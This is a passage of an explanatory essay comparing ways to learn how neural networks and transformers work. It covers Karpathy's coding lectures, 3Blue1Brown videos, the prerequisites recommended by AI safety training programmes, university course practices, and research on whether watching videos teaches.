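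The hardest part of the lecture on manual backpropagation is batch normalization. This step takes the activations for a batch of examples, subtracts their average from each one, and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Every example therefore affects all the others. In a batch of four, raising one activation by 0.01 raises the average by 0.0025. After the subtraction, that activation is up by only 0.0075 and the other three are each down by 0.0025. The gradient has to include all these effects, plus those that come through the standard deviation. Learners compare their answers with PyTorch's, so they know immediately if they have missed an effect.

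The GPT lecture trains on about a million characters of Shakespeare. There are 65 different characters, so random guessing gives a loss of about 4.17. Karpathy adds one component at a time and reports the loss on text that he kept out of training:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct character |
|---|---|---|
| Table of character pairs | about 2.5 | 8% |
| One attention head | 2.4 | 9% |
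| Four smaller heads | 2.28 | 10% |
| With an MLP | 2.24 | 11% |
| Several layers, each adding its output to its input | 2.08 | 12% |
| With layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector | 2.06 | 13% |
| Much larger model, with about 10 million parameters | 1.48 | 23% |

The first attention head helps surprisingly little, partly because the small models use at most eight characters of context. The last model uses 256, and the biggest improvement comes from making everything larger. Attention still matters, because a table of character pairs couldn't use the extra context at all.

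A loss of 1.48 is about 2.1 bits per character, roughly twice Shannon's estimate for English. The two figures use different texts and alphabets, so the comparison is loose. The model's output looks like a Shakespeare play but makes no sense.

In his lecture on tokenizers, Karpathy replaces single characters with longer pieces. The method, byte pair encoding, repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. In "low lower lowest", it could first merge "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", which shortens the text from 16 tokens to 10. GPT-2's tokenizer starts with 256 possible bytes and makes 50,000 merges. Adding one end-of-text marker gives a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which GPT-3 also uses. Tokenization also explains some of the models' odd mistakes. A model that receives "cleverest" as three tokens isn't given its letters, so it can't simply count the e's. Karpathy hopes someone will find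 a way to get rid of tokenizers.

### Microgpt and nanochat

Karpathy has since released a much larger program and a much smaller one, microgpt, which trains and runs a GPT in about 200 lines of Python without PyTorch. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, dates microgpt to February 12, 2026. It has 4,192 parameters and learns to invent names in about a minute on a laptop. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, calls it the result of a "decade-long obsession" with reducing language models to their essentials. It's probably the best thing to read after the GPT lecture, because a learner can trace every number in it.

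Nanochat, from October 2025, has around 8,000 lines of code and covers the whole process of making a chatbot, including the fine-tuning that 3Blue1Brown hasn't reached. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that four hours of training on rented hardware, at about $24 an hour, produces a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation. Twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2.

Nanochat is harder to learn from than its size suggests. Karpathy told Patel that programmers don't write code from top to bottom, and that the finished program doesn't show the order in which he built it. His lectures show that order for the smaller models. He plans to use nanochat as the final project of a new course, LLM101n, which would show the order for nanochat too.

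### What learners gain, and what it costs

After 3Blue1Brown's attention chapter, a viewer can explain what queries, keys and values are for, why a mask hides later tokens during training, and where GPT-3's attention parameters are. A learner who has typed along with Karpathy's GPT lecture can train a small model, change the number of heads and measure the result. If the loss falls almost to 0 within minutes, the likely cause is a missing mask, which lets the model copy the next character instead of predicting it. Sanderson's viewers know enough to work this out, but Karpathy's students can test it in their own code.

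Karpathy's lecture explains less about what a trained model has learned, so Sanderson's chapters and Olah's research are more useful for that. A student can build a GPT without hearing of superposition, and a low loss doesn't show what any particular head does.

The lecture also assumes much more preparation. Karpathy recommends watching the makemore videos first, and the six lectures before it last over ten hours without pauses to write code. Song (2026), in *I Spent a Week Studying Karpathy's Zero to Hero*, needed about ten hours for each two-hour video and spent a week on the first four. At that rate, all eight would take about 80 hours. Song had already seen many of the ideas in books and tutorials, but said none of them had given the same level of understanding. This is only one enthusiastic learner's account, and a complete beginner could easily need longer.

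Python is the most obvious barrier, but there are others. In the Hacker News discussion, one person called the course by far the best of the many resources they had tried, and several others praised it. But another didn't know enough to follow the first video, and someone suggested they use 3Blue1Brown for the mathematics. A parent with a mathematics degree had no time to watch and wanted a text version.

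AI tools have made it easier to avoid the work. Song recommends an assistant that completes code as the learner types, which could remove some of the effort that Karpathy considers essential. Song also admits to having less patience for understanding things deeply now that AI can do so much. For people who don't want to put in that much work, Song thinks the first video is worth watching on its own.

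## What newcomers are told to use, and what learning research says

Unlike Song, who was choosing for one person, people who run courses have to choose for everyone who signs up. Their choices depend a lot on what they want learners to do next.

### What AI safety guides recommend

MIT's *Week 0* is optional preparation for a reading group on AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. By the end, participants should be able to explain roughly how training works and describe the basic parts of a transformer. The main resource is chapters 1 to 6 of the 3Blue1Brown series, which MIT calls "fully sufficient" for these aims. Karpathy's micrograd lecture is one of four optional extras.

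This ranking suits a group that wants conceptual understanding and doesn't ask anyone to write code. Karpathy's first lecture is longer than all six chapters combined and doesn't cover transformers. The choice to stop at chapter 6 is harder to understand, because the next chapter covers MLPs and superposition, which safety researchers have to deal with whenever they look inside a model.

People who want to do mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, get different advice. Neel Nanda leads this work at Google DeepMind. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, he and Smith suggest 3Blue1Brown or a textbook for linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. For neural networks, they prefer Karpathy's micrograd lecture to the longer fast.ai course, which they think takes more effort than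 necessary. They list "The Illustrated Transformer" as another way to look at transformers, and say readers can mostly ignore the difference between encoders and decoders.

Their main exercise is to fill in a template to build a working GPT-2, without copying and pasting. The template comes with tests that check the learner's code. According to the guide, anyone who can do this basically understands the whole architecture. That seems right, but a learner could pass every test without knowing what a trained model uses the architecture for.

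By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then start small research projects. He still recommended 3Blue1Brown for linear algebra. For transformers, he now recommended a coding exercise from ARENA, a hands-on course for future safety research engineers, and offered his own videos as a starting point. He assumed readers already knew introductory machine learning, which may be why Karpathy's lecture was no longer among the basics. He also suggested that newcomers explain each new idea to a chatbot and ask for criticism, pretending someone else wrote the explanation so that the chatbot wouldn't flatter them.

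ARENA has had far more applicants than places, so it publishes its material for people to study at their own pace. Its self-study page doesn't mention any of the six explainers. But HDU CS Wiki, a Chinese study guide, recommends 3Blue1Brown for neural networks, linear algebra and calculus in its adapted version of ARENA's prerequisites, and lists one of Olah's illustrated posts as further reading. Learners need good Python but little prior knowledge of neural networks.

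Watching videos can prepare people for ARENA, even though the course is practical, because its exercises include the coding practice and the preparation only has to cover the ideas.

BlueDot Impact expects applicants to its free 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, to know roughly how companies train and fine-tune language models and what gradient descent does. Anyone who doesn't can take BlueDot's two-hour introduction, about as long as MIT's playlist. The course page mentions none of the six explainers. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so many newcomers may never receive a list like MIT's. In its 2023 review of technical AI safety careers, the charity 80,000 Hours suggested that beginners start with 3Blue1Brown's neural network series.

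Learners' own lists combine the two approaches. *External Resources*, a personal list for people starting in AI safety, rates 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra series "Essential" and Karpathy's course one level lower, "Important". Deep Learning Roadmap's *Grokking the Fundamentals* tells readers to watch the neural network series up to the calculus video, skip that one, and practise with Karpathy's lectures, where they will soon meet calculus.

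| Guide or list | What it prepares people for | 3Blue1Brown | Karpathy | Alammar | Olah's blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Discussing safety research | Neural networks | Optional | No | No |
| 80,000 Hours | Exploring safety careers | Neural networks | No | No | No |
| HDU CS Wiki | ARENA's coding exercises | Neural networks and mathematics | No | No | Further reading |
| Deep Learning Roadmap | Coding, then ARENA | Neural networks | Practice | No | No |
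| Nanda and Smith | Interpretability research | Linear algebra | Neural networks | Another view of transformers | No |
| Nanda's 2025 advice | Interpretability research | Linear algebra | No | No | No |
| *External Resources* | Safety research | Linear algebra | "Important" | No | No |

Counting ARENA and BlueDot, 3Blue1Brown appears in seven of the nine, Karpathy in four, and Alammar and Olah's blog in one each. StatQuest and Welch Labs don't appear. The sample is small and not random. Most of the nine come from well-known programmes or researchers, and the personal lists are easy to find partly because they name these explainers. The nine also draw on each other. *External Resources*, for example, recommends ARENA, BlueDot and several of Nanda's posts.

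Three of the seven guides recommend 3Blue1Brown only for linear algebra. All three are for people who want to do research and who are meant to learn about networks by writing code. The guides with more conceptual aims recommend the neural network series. The learner's purpose therefore explains much of the pattern, but HDU CS Wiki is an exception, and what the course teaches also seems to matter.

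The explainers also recommend each other. At the end of his attention lesson, Sanderson writes that anything by Karpathy or Olah tends to be "pure gold". In the Hacker News discussion of Karpathy's course, the learner who had tried so many others now recommends it mainly to people who want the lower-level details.

### How university courses use the videos

Courses that assign 3Blue1Brown show what teachers think the videos need, but not how popular they are, since plenty of other courses don't assign them. Wellesley College uses the videos as lectures and gives a stopping time for each one. The three required parts total about 45 minutes. WestGrid's *What are neural networks?* (2023) asks students to watch all four of the 2017 videos before an online class on PyTorch.

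An online book for CSE 163, a University of Washington programming course, lists points for students to read before the first video, even though "they won't make much sense yet", and to review afterwards. It also warns that Sanderson's pixel values run from 0 to 1, while the course has used 0 to 255.

A University of Washington lesson combines watching and coding most closely. Students watch under three minutes of the first video while their computers load images of digits. They start training a network with the same layers as Sanderson's and watch another eight minutes while it runs. Afterwards they plot the weights of a different network as images and train a convolutional network, whose small detectors do respond to edges. Students can therefore check the video's suggestion that networks detect edges and loops on the same day they hear it.

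Others give the videos a smaller role. Illinois Wesleyan University lists the first two chapters as a supplement to videos from DeepLearning.AI. Université Paris-Saclay recommends 3Blue1Brown to future students of its AI master's degree, but for linear algebra and calculus. Durham University's general guide, *Generative AI*, refers readers to Sanderson for an overview of language models, with no follow-up task.

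Calvin University gives the most detailed instructions for using Karpathy's lectures. It tells students who choose to watch his first lecture to take notes on the ideas, do some exercises, then watch it again and code along with him. This takes at least five hours, but students don't have to fix typing errors while they're trying to understand backpropagation.

### Whether watching teaches

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned learners to any of these six explainers and then tested what they learned. The best evidence comes from studies of other animations, lectures and courses.

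Höffler and Leutner (2007) combined 26 studies containing 76 comparisons of animations with still pictures. On average, animations improved test results by 0.37 standard deviations, which would put a typical learner ahead of about 64% of those who saw still pictures. The advantage rose to 1.06 standard deviations when people were learning a physical procedure. Understanding a concept like attention doesn't involve learning a physical procedure, so the average may overstate how much animation helps with deep learning.

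Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt warned in 2002 that animations often did better because they contained more information than the still pictures they were compared with. Comparing Sanderson with Alammar would have the same problem, because their lessons differ in far more than movement.

Researchers have also tested what Starmer read about seeing and hearing the same words at once. Mayer, Heiser and Lonn (2001) found that students learned less from a narrated animation about lightning when it also displayed the narration as text, probably because they couldn't read and watch the animation at the same time. Adesope and Nesbit (2012) combined many such studies and found that students learned slightly more from speech with matching text than from speech alone, but this depended partly on whether the lesson had diagrams or animation. What Starmer read may therefore be true of a plain talk but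 not of a StatQuest video, which is full of graphs.

Feeling that you've learned something is poor evidence that you have. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) ran six experiments with 2,225 people. In one, people watched a clip of someone pulling a tablecloth out from under dishes. Those who watched it 20 times were more confident that they could do the trick than those who watched it once. Reading about the trick or thinking about it for longer didn't have this effect. In another experiment, people who had watched a dart thrower 20 times expected to score higher than those who had watched once, but they threw no better.

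Throwing a dart depends on how the movement feels, which a video can't convey. But someone watching Sanderson multiply three rates of change can do the same calculation in their head. The experiments may be more worrying for people who watch Karpathy write code without typing any themselves, since they are watching an expert perform.

Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared lectures with active classes, using ordinary university material and 149 physics students at Harvard. For one class, half the students heard a polished lecture, while the other half tried the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the answers. The two halves swapped for the next topic. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on tests after the active classes, but rated their own learning 0.56 lower. They apparently took the effort as a sign that the class was going badly.

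This is good support for Karpathy's comparison of learning to a gym session. It is weaker support for building a network instead of watching an explanation, because students in the active classes got the explanation too. A viewer could do something similar by pausing a 3Blue1Brown video and working out the next step before Sanderson gives it.

Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies of whether students should try a problem before or after being taught how to solve it, and found that those who tried first did better by 0.36 standard deviations. Barbieri and colleagues (2023) found that studying worked examples improved mathematics results by 0.48 standard deviations, usually compared with students who had to solve the problems themselves. The two findings are compatible if a first attempt helps mainly because a good explanation follows it. Viewers of Karpathy's lectures can get both, but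 only if they stop and attempt each step.

Larger studies of online teaching suggest that video works well as one part of a course. Noetel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 105 trials in higher education. Replacing some existing teaching with video improved results by 0.28 standard deviations. Adding video to existing teaching improved them by 0.80, partly because students spent more time studying. In a free online psychology course, Koedinger and colleagues (2015) found that doing more interactive exercises predicted about six times as much extra learning as watching or reading more. But keen students probably do more exercises anyway, so the exercises may not explain the whole difference.

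For programming, the most relevant new evidence is about AI assistants. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill Karpathy most wants to teach. Participants who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better than those who let it write the code.

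The guides disagree about how learners should use AI coding tools. HDU CS Wiki encourages them to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, so that they can concentrate on higher-level ideas. Nanda thinks coding assistants are great for research but wants people doing ARENA's exercises to use a chatbot only as a tutor and never paste its code. Shen and Tamkin's results support Nanda's advice, at least for people still learning the basics.

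### The argument from motivation

All these studies measure what people learn from a lesson they have agreed to take. In an October 2023 interview with Patel, Sanderson argued that motivation limits learning more than clarity does. If he's right, much of what a good video can do is make someone want another lesson, and a test at the end of a lesson doesn't measure that.

This fits Sanderson's stated aim for the channel, which is to get more people to love mathematics. He believes that such love "begins with deep understanding" and expects a viewer who really understands one idea to want to learn the next. A clear explanation would then be valuable partly because it motivates viewers to keep learning.

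Completion rates for free online courses show how much motivation matters. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) found that only about 3% of the people who signed up for MIT's and Harvard's courses in 2017–18 finished them. Many had probably signed up only to look around, but a course that takes Song's 80 hours will still lose most of the people who start it. The Harvard physics students stayed in the active classes even though they felt they were learning less, but someone working through micrograd alone at home can easily quit.

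AI tutors may strengthen Sanderson's argument, because a learner can now get a clear explanation of almost anything on request but still has to decide what to ask. When he spoke to Patel again in June 2026, they ended by discussing why learning will still depend on human curation.

The feeling of progress that motivates viewers to watch the next chapter can also convince them that they don't need to practise. Kardas and O'Brien's participants became more confident without getting any better. Finding out which effect is stronger would require following viewers for months after the last video and counting how many went on to build or study a network, which none of these studies did.
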